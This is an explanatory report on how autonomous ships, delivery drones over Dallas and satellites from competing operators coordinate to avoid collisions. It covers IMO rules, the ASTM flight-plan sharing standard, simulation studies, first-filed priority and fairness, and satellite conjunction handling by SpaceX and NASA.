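The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but is not yet mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It covers the design, approval and operation of remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even from ashore. A ship can fall under the code even if it has crew on board, according to *A new International Code of Safety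 for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the NUS Centre for International Law's analysis of an advanced draft. The code does not cover small canal boats or the Navy's drone boats.

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee plans to start work on a framework for an experience-building phase at its December 2026 meeting. Work on a mandatory version of IMO's code for autonomous ships is due to begin in 2028. IMO expects to adopt that version by July 1, 2030, and for it to take effect on January 1, 2032.

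Lercher and colleagues report that the code requires autonomous ships to comply with the COLREGs. A ship approved under the code can therefore still face conflicting duties when three vessels meet, and its builder has to choose which duty the software breaks.

IMO is also changing how ships exchange data. Ships already broadcast their position and identity through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which can also carry their heading. A ship that receives another's heading doesn't have to infer it from a radar track, but a false broadcast could lead its software to misjudge whether it must give way. The committee has approved an alternative, the VHF Data Exchange System, which carries more data and adds authentication to make false signals harder to send. IMO expects the new regulations to enter into force on January 1, 2028.

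## Delivery drones of competing companies over Dallas

Companies that fly delivery drones in the suburbs of Dallas share their routes before take-off, whereas ships broadcast their position and heading and have to guess each other's routes. The company that files its plan later has to plan around the earlier one. Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, and its competitor Flytrex have shared airspace in this way since May 2025. Wing (2025) called it the first time two commercial drone delivery services in the United States had done so in daily operations.

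The companies exchange flight plans and keep their drones apart themselves, without an air traffic controller, in an arrangement called uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees it. In July 2024 the agency authorised two companies, Wing and Zipline, to use the same airspace for the first time. All such flights stay below 400 feet (122 metres) and away from crewed aircraft (FAA, 2024). The procedures come from ASTM F3548-21, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021).

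### A Wing flight and a Flytrex flight

Under the standard, an operator files a flight plan called an operational intent, which consists of volumes of airspace, each reserved for a period of time. The operator submits it through software called a service supplier, and a company can run its own.

In an invented example, Wing has already filed a northbound flight when Flytrex receives an order that needs an eastbound one. Each plan has a single volume of airspace, with distances measured from the same street corner.

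| | Wing | Flytrex | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 400–460 m | 0–900 m | 400–460 m |
| North | 0–800 m | 300–360 m | 300–360 m |
| Height | 40–70 m | 50–80 m | 50–70 m |
| Time | 12:03:00–12:04:10 | 12:03:40–12:05:00 | 12:03:40–12:04:10 |

The standard defines a conflict as two plans that share at least one point in space while their times overlap. Wing's and Flytrex's plans share a block of air for 30 seconds. Regulators decide whether flights of equal priority may overlap. Where overlap is not allowed, the flight planned first takes precedence, so Flytrex has to change its plan. It could delay its flight by 31 seconds or fly 21 metres higher (20 would leave the volumes touching, which still counts as sharing a point). If Flytrex's flight had a higher priority, such as for carrying emergency medical supplies, Wing would have to change its plan instead.

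The standard covers only how to detect conflicts. Each company decides for itself how to avoid them, and a flight without a conflict-free route can't take off.

The drones in this example would not have come close. If both flew exactly to plan, Wing's would clear the crossing about 44 seconds before Flytrex's arrived. Wing's drone flies at 20 metres per second and Flytrex's at 15. The reserved times include a margin at each end, 15 seconds for Wing and 10 for Flytrex. Operators reserve more than a drone needs because wind, a late departure or a navigation error can put it somewhere other than planned.

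### Finding other plans without a controller

Before Flytrex's supplier can check for an overlap, it has to find Wing's plan. It queries the discovery and synchronization service, a shared directory that records roughly where each plan is and which supplier manages it. Flytrex's supplier then gets the exact volumes directly from Wing's supplier, with a version number that changes whenever Wing changes the plan. The directory searches on a coarse map, so it returns every overlapping plan but sometimes also returns plans that are only nearby.

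Once Flytrex's supplier has a route without conflicts, it files an entry in the directory with the version numbers of all the nearby plans it checked. If a number is missing or out of date, the directory rejects the entry, and the supplier has to fetch the latest plans and check again. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* is an open-source version of this directory. In a US test report from InterUSS, the directory correctly rejected an overlapping plan that lacked the other plan's number. CANSO's *Uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024) reported that operators and suppliers around Dallas were working to pass InterUSS's automated tests.

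The directory also uses the version numbers to determine which company filed first, without relying on the companies' clocks. If Wing and Flytrex file overlapping plans at almost the same moment, the directory accepts one, which makes the other supplier's list of version numbers out of date. Several synchronised copies of the directory can run at once, and none plans routes or ranks deliveries by importance.

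### What the Dallas figures count

In June 2026 Flytrex and Wing published results for January and February of that year. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, reported about 8,000 delivery operations in overlapping airspace in two suburbs, Little Elm and Wylie. The companies flew simultaneously on 30 of 31 active days, for more than 10 hours a day. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles (2.2 km) from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The companies counted no airspace conflicts, although combined daily flights more than tripled from January to February.

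All of these figures come from the companies. They say in their announcement, quoted at length in Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026), that the system deconflicted 100% of operational intents, but neither the announcement nor the article defines a conflict. If the companies use the standard's definition, no two accepted plans overlapped. The directory should ensure this whenever all the software works, so the result is good evidence that two rivals' systems can work together every day. It doesn't count near misses, so it might omit a drone that strayed out of its own volume and passed close to another.

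The 8,000 flights took place in areas that both companies use, but many would never have met. The companies did not publish how many plans overlapped when first drawn up, how long the later filers waited or which company had to change its plans more often. DroneDJ's *The biggest drone delivery problem may finally be solved* gives nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, which doesn't fit 8,000 in two months unless it describes a later month. The 17 participants that several reports mention are all the suppliers and operators in the FAA's national evaluation, not 17 fleets over Dallas.

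Even if "no conflicts" also meant no collisions, 8,000 flights would be too few to establish safety. The true rate could still be about one collision in 2,700 flights, or one or two a month at 4,000 flights a month.

### Simulated traffic over Denver

Collisions are so rare that researchers have to study them in simulation. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (Evans, Egorov and colleagues, 2023), a study by Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, compared simulated traffic with and without shared flight plans. When a new plan overlapped an earlier one, the software delayed the new flight's departure until the conflict was gone.

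The researchers simulated two kinds of traffic. In the simpler one, drones flew out and back at random over a square 25 kilometres wide. The other used a 5-kilometre square of Denver, where half the flights were deliveries from real warehouse locations and a fifth were inspections along roads and railways. Demand ranged from 100 to 600 flights an hour. The Denver runs covered about 400,000 flight hours for each setting.

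The researchers made the drones deviate from their plans by adding errors in speed, heading and altitude. They sized the volumes so that the drones met a conformance rate of 95%, a measure of how well they stay inside their volumes. Sharing plans still reduced mid-air collisions by about 99% in both kinds of traffic. Raising conformance to 99% made little difference in the simpler traffic.

Participation mattered much more. When only 75% of flights took part, the safety benefit fell by 25% in the simpler traffic and by 41% over Denver. Full participation leaves about one of every 100 collisions that would happen without the system, so 75% participation leaves about 26 in the simpler traffic and 42 over Denver. The Denver result is close to what a simple calculation predicts. A pair of drones is protected only if both file plans. If each has a 75% chance of filing, both do in only 56% of pairs,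 so the benefit should fall by 44%. The smaller drop in the simpler traffic is harder to explain this way.

The 99% reduction stayed roughly constant as traffic grew, but the number of collisions still rose. If collisions grow with the square of the traffic, as the number of possible pairs does, ten times as many flights would cancel the benefit. Evans and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit the number of flights to keep collisions below a target.

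The collision counts are estimates, because collisions between drones with shared plans were too rare to count reliably even in so many flight hours. The researchers counted how often two drones came within 42.5 metres and multiplied by 0.176, the share of such approaches that ended in a collision among drones without shared plans. *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, a summary from Airbus's Silicon Valley research centre, Acubed, lists weather and restricted airspace as questions for further study. Bad weather could push many drones off their plans at once, which the simulation's independent random errors don't capture.

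### NASA's field tests

NASA tested an earlier version of the system with several suppliers at sites in Nevada and Texas, mixing real drones with simulated ones. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) analysed 327 ordinary flights from 23 test runs. Operators could agree to let their flight plans overlap and keep the drones apart by other means, such as onboard equipment. They did so for 208 pairs of flights. Another eight pairs overlapped without an agreement, involving 16 flights, or about 5% of the total, all simulated.

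In seven of the eight pairs, the same supplier managed both flights. Rios and colleagues suspect that some suppliers checked new plans against other suppliers' plans but forgot to check them against their own.

Priority flights caused more trouble. The tests included 21 of them, counting those with special permission to enter a closed area. When first announced, their plans overlapped those of 64 ordinary flights, and 15 of the 64 still overlapped when the priority flight took off. NASA classed this part of the tests as inconclusive, partly because operators often had less than the intended five minutes to respond.

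In one case, a real drone took off without an agreement, although its plan overlapped that of a simulated drone already in the air. The organisers then announced that an area would close within a couple of minutes. The real drone had permission to enter the closed area and flew there, but its operator did not update the plan, so the drone left its reserved volumes. The simulated drone had no permission to stay and could land only by descending through the volumes reserved for the real drone. Anyone assigning blame from a record of who entered whose volume would have blamed the simulated drone, although the real drone's operator had caused the problem.

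### When a drone leaves its volume

During a flight, the supplier compares the drone's reported position with the plan. If the drone is outside its volume or stops reporting for too long, the supplier marks the flight as nonconforming, adds new volumes that cover where the drone is likely to go, and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights. Those suppliers can then ask for the drone's position. If the drone doesn't return to its plan within a set time, the flight becomes "contingent" and can't go back to normal status.

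The standard doesn't specify what the other drones should do next. A supplier that receives the alert can hold its flights on the ground or reroute those already in the air, but the standard doesn't cover last-second avoidance. Drones need their own sensors and avoidance software for that, and two companies' software may be incompatible, as the ORCA examples showed.

Researchers have not established whether shared plans are safe enough without such measures. According to ASTM, shared plans should make collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many operators take part and how often flights go wrong. In *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025) examined whether this reduction meets the safety target, and when operators also need warnings about drones that have left their plans. Another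 NASA report, *Safety Assessment of Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness in UTM Operations*, describes a method for simulating encounters between drones that follow their plans and drones that have left them.

Drones can also come too close while both report that they are following their plans. An FAA pilot programme found that some volumes were too small to contain the drones as reliably as the standard required, and that operators had no common altitude reference (FAA, 2021). If Flytrex measured height from the ground at its launch site and Wing measured it from sea level, climbing 21 metres might not clear the other volume.

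Aircraft outside the system, such as hobby drones and low-flying helicopters, may have no entry in the directory, in which case checking it will not reveal them. The standard can handle a crewed flight only if someone notifies drone operators by publishing a constraint, a volume of airspace that encloses the flight.

### What first-filed priority rewards

First-filed priority makes clear which of two conflicting flights has precedence, but it also gives companies a reason to file before they know what they need. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, warn that if reservations are free and can be cancelled, a self-interested operator in crowded airspace should reserve as much as it can, as early as it can.

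A short calculation shows why. Suppose a company has a probability q of needing a slot, gains v if it uses the slot, and pays f if it doesn't. Reserving is worthwhile if

qv > (1 − q)f, or q > f/(v + f).

If cancellation is free, it is worth reserving any slot the company might use. If a delivery earns $4 and the company pays $1 for each unused slot, it should reserve only slots it has more than a 20% chance of using. The timing of a cancellation also matters, because a slot released an hour ahead can go to another company, but one released 30 seconds before take-off will probably stay empty.

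Companies can also reserve too much space or time for a single flight. In the example, Flytrex can divide its volume at 300 metres east and give each part its own times. The part that crosses Wing's route then starts at 12:04:00 instead of 12:03:40, so Flytrex has to delay its flight by only 11 seconds. If Wing also divided its volume, at 400 metres north, the part in Flytrex's way would end at 12:03:50 and nobody would have to wait. But Wing filed first, so it gains nothing from the extra work.

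ASTM intends operators to reserve the smallest volumes of airspace that safety allows and warns that larger ones could make the airspace less efficient. However, suppliers check whether an operator's drones leave their reserved volumes too often. An operator with a poor record can improve it by reserving larger volumes, which leaves less airspace for the next operator to file.

An operator could use free reservations to block a rival. Seuken and colleagues describe an operator that takes costly detours to fill the airspace a competitor needs, and report that similar behaviour has occurred in crewed aviation. A limit on reservations per operator would make this harder, but a company might get around it by registering as several operators.

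None of these tactics is known to have occurred over Dallas. Both companies mostly fly to order and learn a drone's destination only shortly before it leaves, so it is hard for them to reserve exact routes days ahead. An operator surveying roofs knows its routes much earlier. If it reserves the air above a street for a whole afternoon, it can block urgent deliveries even though the morning would have suited it equally well. This can happen without any attempt to exploit the rule, because priority does not depend on the value of each flight.

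### A race between suppliers

When many operators file flight plans at once, the outcome can depend on computer speed. Jessen simulated this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with two suppliers and one directory (*UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, 2025). A sudden airspace restriction, such as one for a VIP visit, forced the operators of 40 planned flights to file new plans, while a drone already in the air drifted off its plan and also needed a new one.

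Each supplier fetched the nearby plans, checked for overlaps and tried to file the new plan. If another plan had entered the directory in the meantime, the supplier had to start again, up to five times. When all 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, the check alone could take nearly 30 seconds. The drone in the air had only 60 seconds to get a new plan before it had to declare a contingency and perhaps end its flight early. Its operator had to calculate, approve and send it a route in the remaining half-minute.

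Jessen then slowed one supplier's connection to the directory. With equal connections, the directory always rejected one particular flight from the other supplier. As the delay grew, the directory accepted that flight more often. A company could therefore win airspace by moving its servers closer to the directory, and a cyberattack that slowed a rival's connection would have the same effect. The simulated suppliers did not try to reroute or negotiate, so real ones might lose fewer flights, but they would still compete to reach the directory first. Jessen suggests coordinating access to the directory or giving priority to drones already in the air.

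### Fairness and possible remedies

The ASTM standard has no fairness requirements, but it makes suppliers log information that could support such requirements later. Researchers have so far found reason for concern but have not agreed on how to measure fairness. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites a study in which delays fell unevenly on fleet operators depending on when they filed. Unmanned Airspace's *Airbus UTM sequel, addressing fairness in UTM* reported on an Airbus study that found it unclear how first-filed priority affects fairness where most flights are on demand.

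Seuken and colleagues interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies, and found no agreement on what fairness means. Some thought it fair to give priority to whoever files first, because anyone can be first. But this disadvantages operators that can't plan far ahead. *FairFly* (2020), which proposes three ways to calculate a fair division of airspace, warns that smaller operators may stay out of the market without an explicit fairness mechanism.

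Seuken and colleagues think that proposals for regulators to wait for signs of abuse before correcting the rules will fail, because the data can look excellent even when everyone is gaming the system. They compare this to school choice in cities where parents have learned to rank a school first only if it is likely to accept their child. Most children then get their "first choice", although many families wanted a different school. Similarly, a drone company that expects to lose a popular route may never file for it, and the system will still report that it deconflicted 100% of plans. To detect this, regulators would also need to know which routes the operators wanted.

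A deposit would make it costly to reserve airspace and not use it. *Blockchain-based traffic management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2022) proposes that an operator pay tokens for each flight and get some back depending on how closely the flight follows its plan. But if following the plan only means staying inside the reserved volume, operators could get larger refunds by reserving larger volumes. To prevent this, the deposit would have to increase with the amount of space and time reserved.

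*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) suggests raising or lowering an aircraft's priority from one flight to the next according to the detours it has already made, but does not test the idea. Competing companies would need trustworthy records of those detours, since each would gain by exaggerating its own. Other researchers propose auctions or credits, which let operators show how much a route is worth to them.

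### Rules in the United States and Europe

The Dallas flights still depend on individual approvals. To get approval, a service supplier that checks flight plans for conflicts must submit results from an accepted test system, according to the FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*. The FAA wants to replace this approach with general rules, called Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. A companion proposal, Part 146, would cover companies that provide automated data services to drone operators, according to Commercial UAV News.

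The FAA published the Part 108 proposal in August 2025 and sent the final version for White House review on July 10, 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the final version's contents were not yet public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still going on as of December 3, four days before the legal deadline for issuing the rule.

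The proposal would also change right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone flying under Part 108. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

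European rules for drone traffic, called U-space, have applied since January 2023 in zones that national governments designate. They also give airspace to the first operator to request it, though certain flights, such as police and medical missions, have priority. Crewed aircraft in a U-space zone must make their position known electronically unless air traffic control is handling them. Under the American proposal, by contrast, a pilot could often fly without broadcasting, but would then have to spot a small drone in time to give way to it.

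## Satellites of different operators on crossing orbits

A satellite in low orbit is already moving at about 7.6 kilometres per second when its operator learns that another satellite is in its way, and it can't stop to let the other pass, whereas a delivery drone stays on the ground until its operator has found a free route. The satellite's operator also may not know the other operator's plans. The drone companies over Dallas share their operational intents with each other, but no international rule obliges satellite operators to share their plans.

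A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. If both can manoeuvre, their operators have to settle which one will, because two satellites that both move aside can still collide. This differs from the game of chicken, in which two parties that both yield lose only some time.

### From tracking data to a collision probability

According to KeepTrack, most warnings start with the US Space Force, which maintains the public catalogue of objects in orbit. The operator of an active satellite usually knows its position more precisely and can upload an ephemeris, a list of predicted positions that includes planned manoeuvres, with an estimate of their error. Every eight hours the Space Force compares the uploaded ephemerides with the rest of the catalogue. It then sends the operators a message with both objects' predicted positions and uncertainties at closest approach.

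The operator's software turns this message into a probability of collision. If the prediction error is equally large in every direction across the satellites' relative path, and much larger than the satellites, the probability is roughly

P = (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Here d is the predicted miss distance, σ is the standard deviation of the error in each direction, and R is the distance between the satellites' centres at which they would touch. The table uses d = 500 metres and R = 10 metres.

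| Uncertainty σ | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1 in 23,000 | No | Yes |
| 500 m | 1 in 8,200 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | No | No |

As newer tracking data reduce the uncertainty about the satellites' positions, the collision probability first rises and then falls almost to zero. Operators therefore don't move a satellite at the first warning. According to KeepTrack, they follow the updates and act only if the probability stays high as the uncertainty shrinks.

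Many operators move a satellite when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000. But if the satellites' positions are uncertain by 1,000 metres, even a predicted direct hit has a probability of only 1 in 20,000, so an operator with bad enough data would never move its satellite.

Analysts can also disagree about how likely two objects are to collide. In April 2021, a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body passed each other without colliding. European trackers had put the chance of a collision at one in five, while other analyses put it at one in fifty (Silverstein, 2023, *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*).

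### Why the more cautious operator does more of the moving

SpaceX moves its Starlink internet satellites at a much lower collision probability, 3 in 10 million. SpaceX (2026) gives this figure in a half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and says it also uses criteria based on miss distance.

SpaceX's threshold is about 333 times lower than the common one, but SpaceX has to move only about 3.3 times as often if the uncertainty is 200 metres and passes are spread evenly. With that uncertainty, an operator using the common threshold moves for any predicted miss of less than about 450 metres, while SpaceX moves for anything under about 820. The number of passes within a given distance grows with the square of that distance.

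When two satellites will pass between 450 and 820 metres apart, only SpaceX has a reason to act. Both operators have a reason to act on closer passes, but these often cross SpaceX's threshold earlier, while the uncertainty is still large. Once the Starlink satellite has moved, the other operator sees a comfortable distance and does nothing.

According to the filing, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. They moved 1,809 times for a single Chinese satellite, about ten times a day. Outside special agreements, other operators' satellites moved fewer than 20 times for a Starlink satellite. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, since the SpaceX total presumably includes manoeuvres around debris, which can't move out of the way.

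| Reporting period | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| December 2020 – May 2021 | More than 2,000 |
| December 2024 – May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June – November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 – May 2026 | 207,152 |

All four figures come from SpaceX's reports to the FCC. SpaceNews reported the first and Alta Grove the third. Pultarova (2026) added the last two periods together in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* and got more than 355,000 manoeuvres in a year. The counts don't measure danger directly, because SpaceX has lowered its threshold for manoeuvring over time. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of several reasons for the growth in manoeuvres.

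According to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, each manoeuvre uses fuel, which limits a satellite's working life, and can lose the operator revenue if, for example, an imaging satellite misses a picture that a customer ordered. An operator that keeps the common threshold and lets SpaceX move instead saves fuel and avoids losing revenue. SpaceX accepts this burden voluntarily, and unlike the always-yielding robots in the first section, its satellites don't get stuck. But if a second large operator adopted an equally low threshold, both fleets would try to move for each other.

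### When both satellites climb

Suppose satellite A will pass 10 metres above satellite B, but A's operator has tracking data that put A 50 metres above B, while B's operator has data that put B 50 metres above A. Each operator orders its satellite to climb 500 metres to widen the apparent gap, and expects it to pass 550 metres above the other.

| Manoeuvre | True separation |
|---|---|
| Neither moves | 10 m |
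| Only A climbs | 510 m |
| Only B climbs | 490 m |
| Both climb | 10 m |

Either climb alone would have removed the danger, but when both satellites climb, they both use fuel and their separation stays the same. This can happen even when the operators have identical data, if both prefer to climb. That preference is natural because drag from the upper atmosphere gradually pulls low satellites down.

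A rule that one satellite climbs and the other descends would work only if both agreed which one would climb. The Aerospace Corporation (2023) has studied the sea collision rules as a model for space. At sea, the give-way vessel can see the other and correct its turn as the two approach, but a satellite has to act well ahead. Speeding up by about 14 centimetres per second raises the opposite side of its orbit by 500 metres, but the satellite takes half an orbit, or about 48 minutes, to get there.

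The mistake would be easy to catch if each operator learned of the other's plan before carrying out its own. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA, SpaceX and Emergent Space Technologies, explains why delays can prevent this. Suppose the Space Force compares trajectories at 08:00 and 16:00, and two satellites are on course to meet at 20:00. Both operators receive a warning after the first comparison. At 10:00 each decides to move its satellite higher and uploads the new trajectory, and at 15:00 both satellites fire their thrusters. The 16:00 comparison is the first to show that both have moved, which leaves only four hours to plan another maneuver.

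Starlink satellites plan their own manoeuvres, which saves time but leaves human operators less opportunity to telephone each other. The software on board recalculates the satellite's path for the next 48 hours about every ten minutes and checks it against the latest warnings. Those warnings cover a large volume around the path, so the satellite can also test whether a manoeuvre would bring it close to something else. The ordinary flight plan locks twelve hours ahead, after which only the collision-avoidance software may change it. A manoeuvre typically follows within about five hours of the final plan.

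This works well against debris, which keeps to its predicted path. Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two fleets which both plan this way cannot resolve a conjunction safely unless they exchange plans faster. Even agreeing that one fleet will always do the avoiding isn't enough, because the other might be making a routine orbit correction at the same time.

Thiele and colleagues compare the danger to the 2009 collision between the American satellite Iridium 33 and the Russian Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, since Cosmos 2251 was already defunct and could not have manoeuvred. They say the main cause is too little information about manoeuvre plans, which is a problem even if only one satellite moves.

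### Aeolus and Starlink, 2019

On September 2, 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) raised the orbit of its Aeolus weather-research satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite. SpaceX had earlier decided not to move the Starlink because the estimated chance of a collision was only 1 in 50,000. The estimate later rose to 1 in 1,000, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its on-duty operator from seeing ESA's messages about the increase. One news report claimed that SpaceX had refused to move. SpaceX said that if the operator had seen the messages, the company would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move (*Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, The Space Review).

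The Starlink satellite was in an unusually low orbit for a test, and SpaceX had disabled its automatic avoidance. The original collision risk of 1 in 50,000 was about 67 times SpaceX's present threshold for acting. Holger Krag, who directed ESA's space safety work, said that without traffic rules, avoidance depended on the pragmatism of the operators, who were coordinating by email. The Space Review also quotes Steph Earle of the FAA, who preferred to let operators settle each case between themselves because a fixed rule might make the wrong satellite use its fuel.

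### OneWeb and Starlink, 2021

OneWeb, a competitor of SpaceX in satellite internet, launched a satellite on March 25, 2021. In early April it passed near a Starlink satellite at an altitude of about 450 kilometres while climbing to 1,200. CircleID's *Avoiding Low-Earth Orbit Collisions* (2021) gives both companies' accounts. OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, said SpaceX had turned off its automatic avoidance system so that OneWeb could manoeuvre around the Starlink. SpaceX denied switching the system off and said there had never been a risk of collision.

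If OneWeb's account is correct, SpaceX made the encounter safer by turning off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance system. OneWeb could plan its climb only if the Starlink kept to a known path, much as a give-way vessel at sea relies on the stand-on vessel to hold its course. An automatic manoeuvre that OneWeb couldn't predict might have led to the double climb described above. By that September, a SpaceX engineer was describing the companies' working relationship as great, according to SpaceNews.

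Later that year China told the United Nations that it had moved its crewed space station in July and October to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that neither satellite had come close enough to endanger the station. Silverstein suggests that the two countries may have had different tracking data, prediction models or tolerances for risk.

### The Chinese launch of December 2025

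On December 9, 2025, a Kinetica 1 rocket from the Chinese company CAS Space carried nine satellites into orbit. Nearly 48 hours after they separated from the rocket, one of them came within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 kilometres. Michael Nicolls, a vice president at SpaceX, wrote that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of existing satellites. CAS Space answered that it had chosen its launch time to avoid known objects, and that the launch mission had ended long before the approach. Thubron reports in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become* that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell called that answer reasonable.

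Both companies may have been right, because SpaceX describes a gap in the checks at this stage. Checks for a launch end soon after lift-off, and the Space Force can take between one day and several weeks to identify the new satellites and start comparing their paths with others. The satellites' owners can close the gap by uploading trajectories within hours, but here that didn't happen in time. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the orbital data appeared just under 14 minutes before the closest approach, according to SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China*. That is less than a third of the time the 500-metre climb in the example would take.

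In January 2026 Nicolls announced that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres during the year. The Chinese researchers linked the move directly to the near miss. Nicolls presented it as a broader safety measure, because a satellite that fails at the lower altitude falls out of orbit sooner.

### Agreeing in advance who moves

The simplest way to prevent both satellites from manoeuvring to avoid each other is a permanent agreement between their operators. Under the one NASA and SpaceX announced in March 2021, the Starlink satellite always moves. NASA announces its own satellites' manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then sticks to the plan. According to Hejduk and colleagues, the arrangement has worked well, although SpaceX has to do all the avoiding and NASA is less free to change course. They doubt it would still work if several large fleets were manoeuvring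 automatically.

A more general rule can assign the task by what each satellite can do. Satcat's *Rules of the Road* describes a protocol that sorts satellites by how well they can manoeuvre and expects those that can't manoeuvre to leave the action to the other party. Operators can override the assignment. This settles encounters where one satellite manoeuvres better than the other, but two equally capable satellites need a further rule.

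When another operator's satellite climbs or descends through its orbits, SpaceX divides the responsibility for avoiding a collision by time. The other operator acts first, well before the encounter. SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter and moves its own satellite if the risk is still too high. The filing doesn't say when SpaceX takes over, but suppose it is 12 hours before the encounter. If a OneWeb satellite climbs 500 metres 20 hours before, Starlink's software takes the new path into account and the Starlink satellite doesn't need to move. If the OneWeb satellite's thruster fails instead, SpaceX still has 12 hours to act.

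As long as the first operator's final trajectory reaches the second before the handover, the two can't both move without knowing the other's plan. The arrangement also gives them two chances to prevent a collision. It is less successful at sharing the work of avoiding collisions, because the first operator can save fuel by waiting for SpaceX to move. SpaceX says it can't count accurately how often other operators move under these agreements, so its figures don't show whether they wait in this way.

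### The Starling 1.5 experiment

NASA could test a faster system because the orbit of its four Starling satellites brought them close to part of the Starlink fleet. Both fleets plan manoeuvres automatically. In an extended mission called Starling 1.5, NASA and SpaceX set out to build a ground service that would receive planned trajectories, compare each new one with all the others, and report any conjunctions within a minute instead of hours.

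The designers first considered accepting a new trajectory only if it was clear of all those already on file, much like the first-filed rule for the Dallas drones. They dropped the idea because, as Hejduk and colleagues explain, a satellite's predicted path, unlike a drone's reserved volume, shifts with drag even if nobody changes the plan. Two paths that were safely apart yesterday may conflict today, and whichever operator happened to send the next update would then have to move. This would reward operators for updating less often, even though safety requires frequent updates.

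They also rejected a central authority that would choose which satellite moves, because it would need private details about every fleet and operators in different countries were unlikely to accept its orders. Instead, the service puts each risky conjunction on a shared board, where an operator can claim responsibility for it or refuse. If one operator claims it, the other should avoid changing course until the encounter is over. If one refuses, perhaps because its satellite has no working thruster, the other knows that it must act. The board keeps a record, so a national regulator can later check whether an operator it licenses refuses too often.

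A difference in planning speed could still let one operator exploit the other. If operator A has to commit 24 hours ahead and operator B only 12, B can leave the conjunction unclaimed until A moves. Hejduk and colleagues expect regulators to issue guidance on this, and the record would at least show if an operator did it repeatedly.

The experiment was planned for January to September 2024, with an artificially low threshold to test the satellites on encounters that weren't dangerous. Staff could switch off the automatic system and would handle any serious conjunction by hand. NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through the service, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre by itself that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

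That shows the whole process working between two operators' satellites without anyone negotiating by phone or email. But NASA's account doesn't give the number of trials or failures, and it describes only a case in which Starling moved. Cases are harder when both operators claim a conjunction at once, when neither does, or when a claim arrives late.

### Stargaze and the neighbours that don't announce their moves

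Even a fast service can compare only the trajectories that operators submit, so SpaceX has started tracking other operators' satellites itself. Every Starlink satellite carries star trackers, cameras that use the positions of the stars to work out which way the satellite is facing. They also pick up objects passing through their view. *Stargaze* describes how SpaceX combines about 30 million of these sightings a day, from nearly 30,000 cameras, to calculate orbits and detect manoeuvres. Conventional systems observe an object only a few times a day.

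SpaceX's main example dates from October 1, 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 kilometres from another company's satellite, but the other satellite manoeuvred without warning four and a half hours before the approach, cutting the predicted distance to 57 metres. Stargaze detected the change in less than an hour, and the Starlink moved to widen the gap to about 1 kilometre. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* takes these details from a note SpaceX published on October 6, 2026.

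The note also describes a case in which Stargaze was too slow. In August 2026, the updated warning reached a Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before the approach, too late for it to avoid the other satellite using its thrusters. Instead, it turned its body and solar panels edge-on to make itself as small a target as possible, and the two passed 134 metres apart. A message from the other operator before its manoeuvre would have prevented this.

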